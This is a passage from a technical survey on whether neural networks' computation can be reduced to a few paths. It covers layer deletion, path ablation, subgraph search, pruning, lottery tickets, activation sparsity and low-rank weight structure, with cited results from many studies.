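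The term g(x + f(x)) can be divided in more than one way. This method credits g with the output it would produce without f, and credits f and g together with the change that f causes in that output. The terms for all groups of blocks then add up exactly to the network's output.

Large groups of blocks accounted for most of the total squared size of the interactions. In ResNet-18, groups of four to six blocks made up 72% of the total for the predicted class, and groups of three or fewer made up 14%. In ResNet-34, groups of ten had the largest share. The greater number of mid-sized groups only partly explains this, because the average interaction also grew with group size. So although short paths were found to carry most of the gradient, a network's output can't necessarily be explained by a few blocks at a time.

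Yan and colleagues prove that, in a suitably smooth network, multiplying every block's output by a small number λ shrinks a k-block interaction at least in proportion to λᵏ. Scaling down the blocks of the trained networks shifted the interactions towards smaller groups of blocks, but it also changed the networks' outputs. At λ = 0.8, ResNet-18's prediction changed for 27% of images.

The squared size of the interactions was concentrated in a subset of them, though less so in the deeper network. In ResNet-18, the largest 64 of the 255 interactions accounted for 94% of the squared size across all classes, and keeping the largest 128 preserved 88% of predictions. In ResNet-34, the larger half of the 65,535 interactions accounted for 98% of the squared size, but the rest still mattered for accurate predictions. The set of largest interactions varied with the image and the predicted class, but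 the images shared a core set.

Large interactions can cancel, so these shares of squared size are not shares of the output. The calculation also relies on runs with most blocks turned off, a condition the network was never trained for. Some of the high-order interactions may reflect its erratic behavior in that state.

### Deleting layers from language models

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) repeated the single-layer deletion experiment on a transformer language model, with similar results. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer made predictions almost imperceptibly worse.

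In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, then tested the models on a million tokens of text. Changing the first layer was catastrophic, but otherwise the models typically kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. Deeper models were more robust, and swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one. Lad and colleagues suggest that these models, like Veit and colleagues' networks, contain ensembles of shallow subnetworks. They also suspect that GPT-2 is especially robust because its training included dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network and so encourages redundancy.

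Deleting one layer of GPT-2 small reduces its 26¹² paths to 26¹¹, a loss of 96%. Most predictions can survive this deletion, so the proportion of paths removed is a poor measure of the damage.

Testing which layers depend on each other is more informative. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much each later layer's contribution to the residual stream changed. Their main results come from ten mathematical word problems. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed later layers' contributions considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but affected the model's output just as much. In a variant, they skipped the layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect at later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half then had almost no effect, except for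 a few layers near the top.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model's layers mostly refines the prediction for the current token, with each layer making a fairly independent adjustment. If they are right, this removes a large part of the exponential path count. Twenty blocks have 2²⁰ combinations, but if no block affects what the others compute, their joint contribution is a sum of only 20 terms. However, the independence is approximate, and small effects between many pairs of layers could add up. Independence in the second half also doesn't reduce the number of paths in the first half, where layers build on each other.

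They also found no sign that models use longer chains of layers for more difficult mathematics or for questions that require more reasoning steps.

### Removing attention paths by length

Deleting a layer removes short and long paths together. For attention-only transformers, Elhage and colleagues devised a method that removes only the paths above a given length. It runs the model several times on the same text, without computing each path's term separately.

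1. The first run is normal and records every head's attention pattern. All later runs use these recorded patterns.
2. In the second run, each head computes its output, which is saved, but the model adds zero to the residual stream in its place. The stream contains only the embedding throughout, so the prediction uses only the direct path. Each saved output is what a head produces from the embedding alone.
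3. In the third run, the model adds the outputs saved in the second. The prediction now uses the direct path and all single-head paths. Meanwhile the heads compute new outputs from this fuller stream, and these include the paths through two heads.
4. The fourth run adds the outputs saved in the third, which brings the two-head paths into the prediction. In a two-layer model, this restores the original output.

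Elhage and colleagues recorded the loss, a measure of prediction error, at each stage. The drop in loss from the third run to the fourth is the combined benefit of all two-head paths. A model with L layers needs L + 2 runs, so a 12-layer model needs 14, even if it has 13¹² paths. The method gives only one number for all paths of a given length, so it can't show which of them matter.

Elhage and colleagues found that the two-head paths in their two-layer model made little difference, even taken together. Most of the benefit came from single-head paths, particularly those through the second layer. The researchers concluded that anyone trying to understand this model could set the two-head paths aside.

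That conclusion covers only the OV side, meaning what heads copy. The attention patterns were recorded from the intact model, so they keep every influence that first-layer heads have on where second-layer heads attend. This model's induction heads depend on such an influence, so removing the two-head terms leaves the model's most important interaction between heads in place. Elhage and colleagues later found that a software bug had made one of their diagrams understate how much the heads interact. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also use a second head from the first layer.

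They also expected two-head paths to matter more in larger models. The number of pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers, and the number of triples with the cube. A pair can also do things a single head can't easily do, such as finding the subject of the previous clause. So the two-layer result is weak evidence about a model with dozens of layers.

### Why long attention paths might carry little

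Dong and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect long paths to be weak. They consider a network made only of attention layers, with no MLPs or bypasses, and let r measure how far the vectors at different positions are from being identical. They prove that after one layer with a single head, this distance is at most

c r³

where c depends on the size of the weights. The cube arises because each position's output is a weighted average over all positions. Two positions can get different outputs only if their attention patterns differ, and when the vectors are within r of each other, the relevant difference in patterns is of order r². The vectors being averaged differ by order r, which supplies the third factor. If c = 1 and r starts at 0.5, three layers reduce it to 0.125, then 0.002, then less than 10⁻⁸. Dong and colleagues call this rank collapse, because the matrix of vectors approaches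 rank one, with the same vector at every position.

Dong and colleagues confirmed the effect in trained language models. When they removed the bypasses from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the vectors at different positions quickly became almost identical. This does not happen when the bypasses are in place, which they attribute to the short paths. They infer that such networks depend mainly on short paths, since long ones pass through many rounds of averaging.

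The theorem doesn't prove this for ordinary transformers, which have bypasses. Each head in them computes its attention pattern from the whole residual stream, which has not collapsed, so the cubic argument doesn't apply directly to a long path. Dong and colleagues' upper bound for networks with bypasses is too loose to imply any collapse. Even a fully collapsed path can add the same vector at every position, which could shift the predictions.

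Dong and colleagues found more direct evidence by isolating paths in small trained networks with six layers and two or three heads per layer. The networks learned to memorise random labels, sort letters or find the outermost points in a set. After training, the researchers sampled paths of a single length, added up their outputs and used only that sum to make predictions. Single-head paths reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks. Longer paths did little better than guessing, and the direct path contained no useful information.

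This shows that long paths are poor predictors on their own, but they could still be useful as corrections to the short ones. In the experiment by Tiberi and colleagues described earlier, a path that performed at chance on its own improved the network when combined with a good one. Dong and colleagues' test also used only a sample of long paths, so it can't rule out that the many long paths of a large model are important together.

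### Searching for a small sufficient subgraph

Kervadec and colleagues tested for sparsity in much larger models by asking how small a part of the computation could reproduce the output. They studied ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral, on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia.

A graph can represent each run of a model. Its nodes are the states of the residual stream at each token position, before and after each component layer. Each edge is a single contribution to one of these states, such as the vector that one head moves from one token to another, the output of an MLP at one token, or the state carried unchanged past a layer. For a 100-token input, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges.

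Their method, s-Trace, scores each edge by the size of the vector it carries, divided by the total size of all vectors entering the same node. A greedy search starts from the final state of the last token and adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into it. The edges leading into that edge's source then become candidates too. The search keeps adding the highest-scoring candidate, never reconsidering earlier choices, until the subgraph contains a set number of edges.

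Kervadec and colleagues then ran the model with all edges outside the subgraph set to zero and compared its predictions with the full model's by total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each token. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. If the full model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the subgraph gives them 0.5 each, the distance is 0.2.

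| Share of edges | Edges in the 100-token example | What the subgraph recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | Fewer than 502 | Very little |
| 0.1% | 5,022 | The most likely token |
| 1% | 50,221 | The top 40–60% of the probability mass |

Recovering more than about 60% of the probability takes roughly ten times as many edges, or around half a million in the example. So the model's first choice of token depends on a small part of the graph, while its full set of predictions depends on much more of it. More uncertain predictions tended to need larger subgraphs, although the average correlation was only 0.22.

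In Qwen3-14B, about half of the edges in the 0.1% subgraph were attention edges, compared with over 99% in the full graph. The subgraphs for two randomly chosen inputs shared about half of the heads, MLPs and bypasses that appeared in either one.

As a baseline, Kervadec and colleagues ran the same search with random scores. Purely random scores would select almost only attention edges, so they strengthened the baseline by selecting bypasses and MLPs first. The s-Trace subgraphs did better than this baseline at every size.

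A vector's size is still an imperfect guide to its importance. Later components may not respond to a large vector, another vector may cancel it, and a small vector may determine the output. Kervadec and colleagues tried several other scores, including the angle between each vector and the state it contributes to, but size generally worked best. Because their search can miss smaller sufficient subgraphs, they treat the sizes it finds as an upper limit on how large such a subgraph has to be.

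A subgraph that can reproduce the output alone is sufficient, but other edges might do the same job. To test whether the chosen edges are also necessary, Kervadec and colleagues removed them and kept the rest. Removing fewer than 0.01% of the edges had little effect, but removing more than that soon ruined the predictions. They left the bypasses in place because removing them would obviously break the model. The result shows that the rest of the graph can't replace the chosen edges as a group, but some of those edges may still be unnecessary, since the predictions would also fail if only a few of the thousands removed were essential.

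The inputs were also short, averaging about 40 words. The number of attention edges grows with the square of the input's length, so a 1,000-token input would have roughly 100 times as many as the 100-token example. If the 0.1% share stayed the same, the subgraph would have about half a million edges. The share might fall for longer inputs, but the experiment did not test this.

Even at 0.1%, the number of paths can be very large. Suppose a subgraph keeps only the MLPs and bypasses at a single token position in a 32-layer model. It has one bypass edge around each attention layer and two edges at each MLP, for a total of 96. A path can go through or skip each of the 32 MLPs, so these edges form 2³² paths, or about 4.3 billion.

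## Pruning and lottery-ticket studies

Pruning removes individual weights, which are smaller units than a network's blocks, heads or edges. Engineers have long used it, usually to reduce the computing resources needed to run a network. It sets the chosen weights to zero for every input, and many trained networks still work after losing most of their weights. A path through single neurons disappears if any weight along it is zero, so pruning might seem a direct way to limit the number of paths.

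### Choosing which weights to remove

The simplest method is magnitude pruning. An engineer trains the network, deletes the weights closest to zero, retrains the rest and repeats. This assumes that small weights matter least, but a small weight can have a large effect if it multiplies a large input.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, ranked weights by how much their removal would increase the training error, E. Changing each weight uₖ by a small amount δuₖ changes the error by approximately

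δE ≈ Σ gₖ δuₖ + ½ Σ hₖₖ δuₖ² + ½ Σ hⱼₖ δuⱼ δuₖ

where the last sum runs over pairs of different weights. Here gₖ is the slope of the error with respect to weight k, hₖₖ is its curvature, and hⱼₖ describes how two weights interact. In a fully trained network the slopes are close to zero, so the first sum drops out. Le Cun and colleagues also ignored the interactions, which leaves only the curvature term. Deleting weight k means changing it by −uₖ, so its estimated cost, which they call its saliency, is

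sₖ = hₖₖ uₖ² / 2

A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 400 has a saliency of 2, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 1 has a saliency of 0.5. Magnitude pruning would delete the first weight, but pruning by lowest saliency would delete the second.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the formula on a network with 2,578 parameters that recognized handwritten digits. The formula's predictions were accurate for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the total. With retraining, the researchers could delete about 60% of the parameters with almost no loss of performance.

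The formula became less accurate after that partly because it ignores interactions between weights. Suppose the error is ½(u₁ + u₂)² and the two weights are 1 and −1, so that they cancel. Each has a saliency of 0.5, but deleting both leaves the error unchanged. If the error is instead ½(u₁ + u₂ − 2)² and both weights are 1, each saliency is again 0.5, but deleting both raises the error by 2. A saliency score describes a weight's importance only while all the others are in place. Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, criticised the formula for ignoring these interactions and warned that magnitude pruning often removes the wrong weights.

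### How many paths pruning removes

The example network from earlier has ten matrices linking eleven layers of 1,000 neurons, which gives it 10⁷ weights and 10³⁰ paths from any one input neuron. Suppose pruning removes 90% of the weights, leaving each neuron with 100 of its 1,000 outgoing connections. A path then has 100 options at each of ten steps, so 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ paths remain. This is only one in ten billion of the original paths, but 10²⁰ is still far too many to examine.

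| Weights kept | Connections per neuron | Weights left | Paths from one input neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 10³⁰ |
| 10% | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10²⁰ |
| 1% | 10 | 100,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| 0.4% | 4 | 40,000 | about 10⁶ |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |

After pruning, the number of paths still grows exponentially with depth as long as each neuron keeps more than one connection to the next layer. The number of paths also depends on where the remaining weights are. In a network with 1,000 neurons per layer and ten layers of connections, keeping 10% of the weights leaves each input neuron with about 10²⁰ paths if the weights are spread evenly, but about 10²⁵ for each connected input neuron if they all run between the same 316 neurons in each layer.

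Deleting individual weights from a transformer may not change its number of computational paths. Information can pass through a head even after it has lost 90% of its weights, so a heavily pruned GPT-2 small still has 26¹² paths through heads and MLPs. Only removing whole heads or MLPs lowers that number.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

If a network needs only a tenth of its weights, one might expect to be able to train the small version from the start. In practice, sparse networks usually learn more slowly and end up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found an exception, using this procedure:

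1. Give a network random initial weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete a share of the smallest weights, typically 20%.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved initial values.
5. Train the resulting sparse network. To prune further, return to step 3.

The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a randomly initialised dense network contains a much smaller subnetwork that, when trained alone from the same initial values, can match the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

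The smallest network in "The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" was a digit classifier with 266,000 weights. A ticket (a pruned network reset to its original initial values) with 21% of the weights learned faster than the full network, reaching its lowest validation loss 38% sooner. A ticket with 3.6% of the weights, or about 9,600, still did as well as the full network. With new random initial values, the tickets began to do worse than the full network when about 21% of the weights were left. The pattern of connections alone therefore does not explain the tickets' success.

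Before pruning, this network has three weight matrices and 784 × 300 × 100 × 10 paths from pixels to outputs, or about 235 million. With 3.6% of the weights left, about 60,000 paths would remain if the surviving weights were spread at random.

Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, but did not test, that ordinary training works by finding and training a well-initialised subnetwork. If that were true, most of a dense network's weights might have little to do with what it has learned.

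In deeper image networks, the procedure found tickets only if the researchers changed the learning rate. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) examined why in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They pruned the network ResNet-20 to 16.8% of its weights and reset these to their initial values. After retraining, its accuracy was 3.2 percentage points below the full network's and no better than a randomly pruned network's. But when they instead reset the weights to their values from around step 500 of 63,000, a method called rewinding, the sparse network matched the full network's accuracy. ResNet-50, a larger network trained on a harder task, needed rewinding to a point about 5% of the way through training.

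To explain the difference, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network from the same starting point, with the training examples in different orders. They mixed the two sets of final weights in varying proportions. If every mixture performs well, the starting point largely determined where training would end up. At the highest sparsities, subnetworks matched the full network only when they passed this test, and in larger networks they passed it only after some initial training of the full network. These experiments therefore don't show that a large network's random initial weights already contain a winning ticket.

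Mild pruning doesn't need to select weights carefully. VGG-16 could lose up to about 83% of its weights at random and still train to full accuracy, although ResNet-20 could lose only about 20%. So when a network keeps its accuracy after heavy pruning and retraining, it may simply have been much larger than its task required, and the remaining weights need not be special.

Finding tickets this way takes a lot of compute, since it can mean training a network 15 or more times. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists efficiency and scalability among the open problems.

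### Subnetworks that work without training

Frankle and Carbin's tickets have to be trained before they are useful. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, kept every weight at its random initial value and learned only which ones to delete. In wide and deep enough networks, the resulting subnetworks classified small images as well as fully trained networks did. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 matched the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34.

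*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) shows that for any target network with bounded weights, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork with roughly the same accuracy. As a simplified example, suppose the target has a connection of strength 0.37, and the random network has 20 parallel routes with random strengths in the same place. These routes have about a million (2²⁰) subsets, and the strengths in at least one subset will very probably add up to almost exactly 0.37. Deleting the other routes leaves a good copy of the connection.

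Each extra route doubles the number of subsets, so the random network doesn't have to be enormous. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) cites a later proof that, for ReLU networks, the random network needs to be only twice as deep as the target and wider by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the product of the target's width and depth.

The full random network can't classify images. The subnetwork gained that ability only because the researchers used training data to choose which weights to delete, so the choice of deletions contains everything that was learned. This weakens pruning as evidence of learned structure. If a search over deletions can produce an ability that the full network lacks, finding a small subnetwork that performs a task does not show that the full network performs it the same way.

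Pruning can create an ability that the original network lacked. This risk is greatest for methods that choose deletions to improve performance on a task. Retraining after pruning raises a similar problem, because the remaining weights can learn to do something new. A method that deletes weights by a fixed rule and leaves the rest unchanged is much less likely to create an ability, so its results are better evidence about the original network.

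### Winning tickets in BERT

BERT is a transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words. Users then adapt it to a particular task with a second round of training, called fine-tuning. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020) started from the weights after the first round. On every task they tried, they could remove between 40% and 90% of the weights and still fine-tune the remaining subnetwork to full accuracy.

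On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a subnetwork with 30% of the weights scored 82.6%, compared with 82.4% for the full model. A randomly pruned network of the same size scored 67.5%. The original subnetwork scored 61.0% when its weights started from random values. Unlike in mild pruning of VGG-16, performance depended on which weights remained and on their values from earlier training.

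Most subnetworks didn't work well on tasks other than the one used to find them. The exception was a subnetwork found using BERT's original training task, filling in missing words. It kept 30% of the weights and worked across the other tasks.

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, asked whether the parts that survive pruning could help explain how BERT works. They removed whole heads and MLPs from fine-tuned models while keeping at least 90% of performance. On one task, about half of the heads and three quarters of the MLPs remained. BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 small, so it has the same 26¹² paths. With six heads left in each layer and nine MLPs in total, the pruned model would have 7¹² × 2⁹ paths, or about 7 × 10¹².

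The parts that survived pruning revealed little about how BERT works. Prasanna and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with five different random initialisations of the output layer, and a different set of heads survived each time. Agreement between the five runs ranged from 0.15 to 0.32 depending on the task, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. At any stage of pruning, most heads had similarly low importance scores, so many different choices of which heads to keep would have worked about equally well. The surviving heads' attention patterns did not explain their success either.

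Subnetworks built from the parts that pruning had discarded, plus a random selection of surviving parts to reach the same size, averaged 0.67 across the tasks after fine-tuning. This was about as good as older language-processing networks. Random selections of heads and MLPs mostly did as well as the carefully chosen ones. This redundancy makes the model easy to prune, but it also makes a part's survival weak evidence of its function.

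### How far language models can be pruned

Retraining a large language model is expensive, so two pruning methods that avoid it became standard: SparseGPT, published by Frantar and Alistarh in 2023, and Wanda, published soon afterwards by Sun and colleagues. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *To Reason but Not to Stop* that this kind of pruning treats each weight matrix separately and is meant to preserve its outputs on some sample text. Wanda scores a weight by its size and the typical size of its input. SparseGPT uses curvature and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones.

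Researchers often measure the damage from pruning by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. The damage varies greatly between models. According to *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026), removing half of the weights with the pruning method Wanda led to a perplexity of 9.8 in a Mistral model but 55.6 in a Llama 3 model.

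Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, showed that retraining allows much heavier pruning. Their method uses a version of Le Cun and colleagues' saliency formula, with a running average of squared gradients in place of the curvature. It ranks the weights of all layers together and gradually removes the lowest-ranked ones while training continues. The table gives perplexities for Llama 2 7B, which scores 5.47 before pruning.

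| Weights removed | SparseGPT alone | SparseGPT, then retraining | Jang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 26.02 | 7.74 | 7.52 |
| 90% | 1,514 | 13.41 | 11.60 |
| 95% | 5,619 | 18.75 | 13.48 |
| 99% | numerical failure | 35.53 | 19.67 |

The first column is the best evidence about the original network, and it shows that the model needs far more than 10% of its weights if they are not retrained. The other columns show how well a small fraction of the weights can predict text after training on another 524 million tokens. Even at 99% sparsity, about 70 million weights remain.

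Jang and colleagues also compared pruned models with small unpruned ones. A 1.3-billion-parameter model with 90.5% of its weights removed had a perplexity of 25.23, while an unpruned model from the same family, with about as many weights as the pruned model had left, had a perplexity of 27.60. The margin was similarly narrow for a pair of newer Qwen2.5 models. At this level of sparsity, pruning a large model does little better than training a small one, so it probably hasn't isolated a small set of weights responsible for most of the large model's performance.

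### Which abilities fail first

Pruning can greatly reduce a model's accuracy while raising its perplexity only modestly. When Jang and colleagues removed 70% of the weights of Qwen3-8B, its perplexity rose from 6.93 to 9.00, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 87.64% to 28.05%. Its score on a factual question test fell less steeply, from 25.9% to 14.4%. At 90% sparsity, the scores were 2.35% and 5.6%, respectively. In one problem about a worker's pay, the 70%-sparse model calculated the overtime rate correctly but added one hour of overtime instead of five.

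*You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models has many small MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B normally uses eight. With six, it kept 97.5% of its score on knowledge questions and slightly more on longer tasks. With two, it kept 60.4% on knowledge questions but only 13.5% on mathematics and code. In eight of the nine models tested, the heaviest cuts lowered scores most on mathematics and code.

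One possible reason mathematics fails first under pruning is that errors accumulate over a long solution. If the chance of getting each step right falls from 99.9% to 99%, the chance of getting 100 steps right falls from 90% to 37%, while a one-step answer is hardly affected. Mathematics would then fail first even if pruning damaged every ability equally, and the order of failure would be weak evidence of where in the network an ability is located.

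Nguyen and colleagues found that pruning can stop reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer, from finishing. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that it had solved before pruning. When they raised the share of deleted weights from 50% to 60%, the rate of wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%, but the share of attempts that never finished rose from 3.8% to 16.8%. Many of the unfinished attempts had reached the correct answer and then looped until they hit the length limit. Quadrupling the limit barely improved accuracy.

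But when the researchers fed the pruned model the original model's solutions, it still assigned a probability above 0.9 to stopping at the right place. Adding a single direction to the residual stream also made pruned models finish more often and score higher. So some of the apparent loss of reasoning was a failure to stop, and measuring only next-token predictions on existing text would have missed that failure.

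In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang and Lange (2026) pruned models that turn spoken-style requests into commands for household devices. The models lost specific details, such as the right device or setting, before they lost the general intent of a request. Ordinary models got suddenly worse after a small amount of pruning, while mixture-of-experts models tolerated much more.

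Whether a weight is redundant depends on the test. A weight that hardly affects average perplexity may still be needed for a long calculation or an unusual request that the test doesn't include.

### Neurons that are inactive on a given token

Pruning removes the same weights for all inputs, but a network can also use different neurons on different tokens. If a neuron outputs zero on a token, the paths through it contribute nothing on that token.

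Inactive neurons are easy to count in models that use ReLU, because their outputs are exactly zero. *BitSparse* (2026) examines two models that use squared ReLU. In a small GPT-style model, the share of outputs that were zero rose from about 50% to 82% during training. In Nemotron-H, which has 8 billion parameters, it was about 93%.

Most current language models use a different design called SwiGLU, including Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral, as *Prox* (2026) notes. It has three weight matrices, here called P, G and D:

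MLP(x) = D (P x ⊙ SiLU(G x))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, but it gives small negative values for negative inputs where ReLU gives zero. A neuron's output is almost never exactly zero, so researchers have to decide how close to zero it must be for them to treat the neuron as inactive. Smooth functions may not be essential to good performance, since *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) finds that their advantage over ReLU is minor.

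In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured the largest share of neuron outputs they could set to zero while keeping 99% of the model's accuracy, averaged over nine benchmarks. For each token, they kept the largest outputs until their absolute values added up to a chosen fraction of the total, and set the rest to zero.

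| Model family | Smallest model tested | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 50% (1 billion parameters) | 74% (27 billion) |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | 44% (1 billion) | 52% (8 billion) |
| Qwen2.5 | 47% (0.5 billion) | 66% (32 billion) |

Larger models generally tolerated more zeros. The experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B were at least as sparse as ordinary MLPs, which adds to the sparsity from using only 8 of 128 experts per layer. The share of zeros tolerated also varied considerably between tasks.

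These shares still leave many active neurons. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers with 21,504 MLP neurons each, so removing 74% leaves about 5,600 per layer, or around 345,000 for every token. This reduces the number of paths that either go through one MLP neuron or skip the MLP at each layer from about 4 × 10²⁶⁸ to about 2 × 10²³², if every layer has the average share of active neurons.

The set of active neurons changes with the input. A neuron that is inactive on three tokens out of four may be essential on the fourth, so a full account of the model has to include it. Activation sparsity reduces the number of neurons to examine when explaining one prediction, but not the number to explain across all inputs.

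### Whether pruned networks are easier to read

Pruning would help interpretation more if the remaining weights and neurons were easier to understand. Frankle and Bau (2019) tested this on ResNet-50 in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* by counting the units that respond to concepts people can recognise. The count neither rose nor fell much until they had removed more than 90% of the parameters, when accuracy also began to fall.

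Other measurements also give little evidence that pruning makes units easier to interpret. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) scored units by how well one can predict which images will activate them. The correlation between this score and the amount of pruning was 0.092, which was not significant. *Building Sparse Deep Feedforward Networks using Tree Receptive Fields* (2018) studied text classifiers and scored neurons by whether the words most associated with them had similar meanings. Pruned and retrained networks scored lower than dense ones in most cases.

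There is no strong reason to expect pruning to make a network easier to interpret. Pruning methods keep weights that help preserve the network's performance, whether or not a person can describe what those weights do. If a neuron has two unrelated but useful functions, a good pruning method will preserve both. Heavy pruning could even make the network harder to interpret by forcing the remaining neurons to take on more functions. Similarly, compressing a computer file removes redundancy but usually makes the file harder to read.

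The ease of pruning is good evidence that networks have redundant weights, but not that the remaining weights are easy to understand. Direct tests of this have been limited to scoring single units in image and text classifiers, and none examined whether connections in a pruned language model are easier to follow. The tests also started from networks trained without any pressure to use few connections, and a network trained with sparse weights from the start might organise its computation differently.

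## Low-rank structure and the splitting of weights into simple parts

Pruning removes individual weights that a network can do without. A matrix with no zeros can also be simple if it has low rank, which means that its output depends on only a few directions in its input and varies along only a few directions. A person could then describe the matrix by listing those directions instead of every entry.

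### Rank and singular values

The simplest kind of matrix measures how far its input points along one fixed direction, then outputs a second fixed vector scaled by the result. It has rank one. The rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. Singular value decomposition (SVD) gives one such sum, in which the input directions are at right angles to each other and so are the output directions. Each term has a strength, called its singular value. With semicolons separating the rows,

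(5, 4; 4, 5) = (4.5, 4.5; 4.5, 4.5) + (0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5)

The first term on the right multiplies vectors along (1, 1) by 9, and the second multiplies vectors along (1, −1) by 1, so the singular values are 9 and 1. The matrix has rank two, but the first term alone accounts for all but 1.2% of the sum of its squared entries. Effective rank measures how close the matrix is to rank one. We divide the singular values by their sum to get shares of 0.9 and 0.1, then apply the entropy formula used earlier for paths of unequal strength, which gives e^0.325, or about 1.38.

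Dropping the second term would still do great damage if most inputs lay along (1, −1), because the first term maps those inputs to zero. So whether a low-rank matrix can replace a full one depends on the inputs as well as the singular values.

### The limit built into attention heads

An attention head in GPT-2 small uses a 64 × 768 matrix to compress each residual stream vector to 64 numbers, and a 768 × 64 matrix to expand them again. The head's OV matrix is the product of these two matrices. Every output is a combination of the second matrix's 64 columns, so the OV matrix has rank at most 64. The QK matrix has the same limit for the same reason.

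Random weights obey this limit too, so it is no evidence about training. It also applies only to single heads. The 12 heads in a layer can together write to 12 × 64 = 768 directions, the full width of the stream, and each MLP matrix can have rank 768 as well. Evidence of learned low rank would have to show a head using far fewer than 64 directions, or an MLP matrix far fewer than 768. (Rank collapse in pure attention networks is a different matter, since it concerns activations and not weights.)

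### Removing the small singular components

Trained matrices are not close enough to low rank that one can simply discard their smaller singular components. *SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that shrinking the language model LLaMA-7B by 20% with plain SVD raised its perplexity from 5.68 to about 20,000. For a square matrix, a 20% reduction means keeping the largest 40% of the singular directions, since each one takes two vectors to store. Perplexity rose only to 7.94 when the choice of what to discard took the model's typical activations into account. So there is some redundancy, but it can't be identified from the singular values of the weights alone.

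Removing components from a single matrix can even improve a model's accuracy. *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) introduced LASER, which keeps only the largest singular components of a chosen matrix, without retraining. Applied to a late MLP layer of GPT-J, it raised accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.1% to 24.0%. *How Truncating Weights Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) suggests that this works because some MLP components store general associations between words, such as which word commonly follows another, and these can outweigh the answer that the context calls for.

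This suggests that the discarded components had an effect, though an unhelpful one on that task. LASER also searches for the layer and the amount of truncation that give the best score, so it carries the same risk as pruning methods that choose deletions by task performance.

### Low-rank changes to a trained model

The evidence for low rank is much stronger for changes to weights than for the weights themselves. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020, *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*) fine-tuned RoBERTa by adjusting only 200 numbers, which a fixed random projection converted into changes to all the weights. This achieved 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning on a paraphrase-detection task.

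*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) turned the idea into a standard tool. It freezes a matrix W and learns an update BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows, so the update has rank at most r. For a 768 × 768 matrix and r = 4, this means training 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. In GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough for some tasks.

Later work found that the required rank depends on how much the model has to learn. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when a dataset exceeded the update's capacity. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, a rank-one update was enough. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement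 learning without a limit on rank makes updates of nearly full rank, while changing only 5–30% of the weights. A rank-one update can therefore be enough even when unrestricted training would produce an update of much higher rank.

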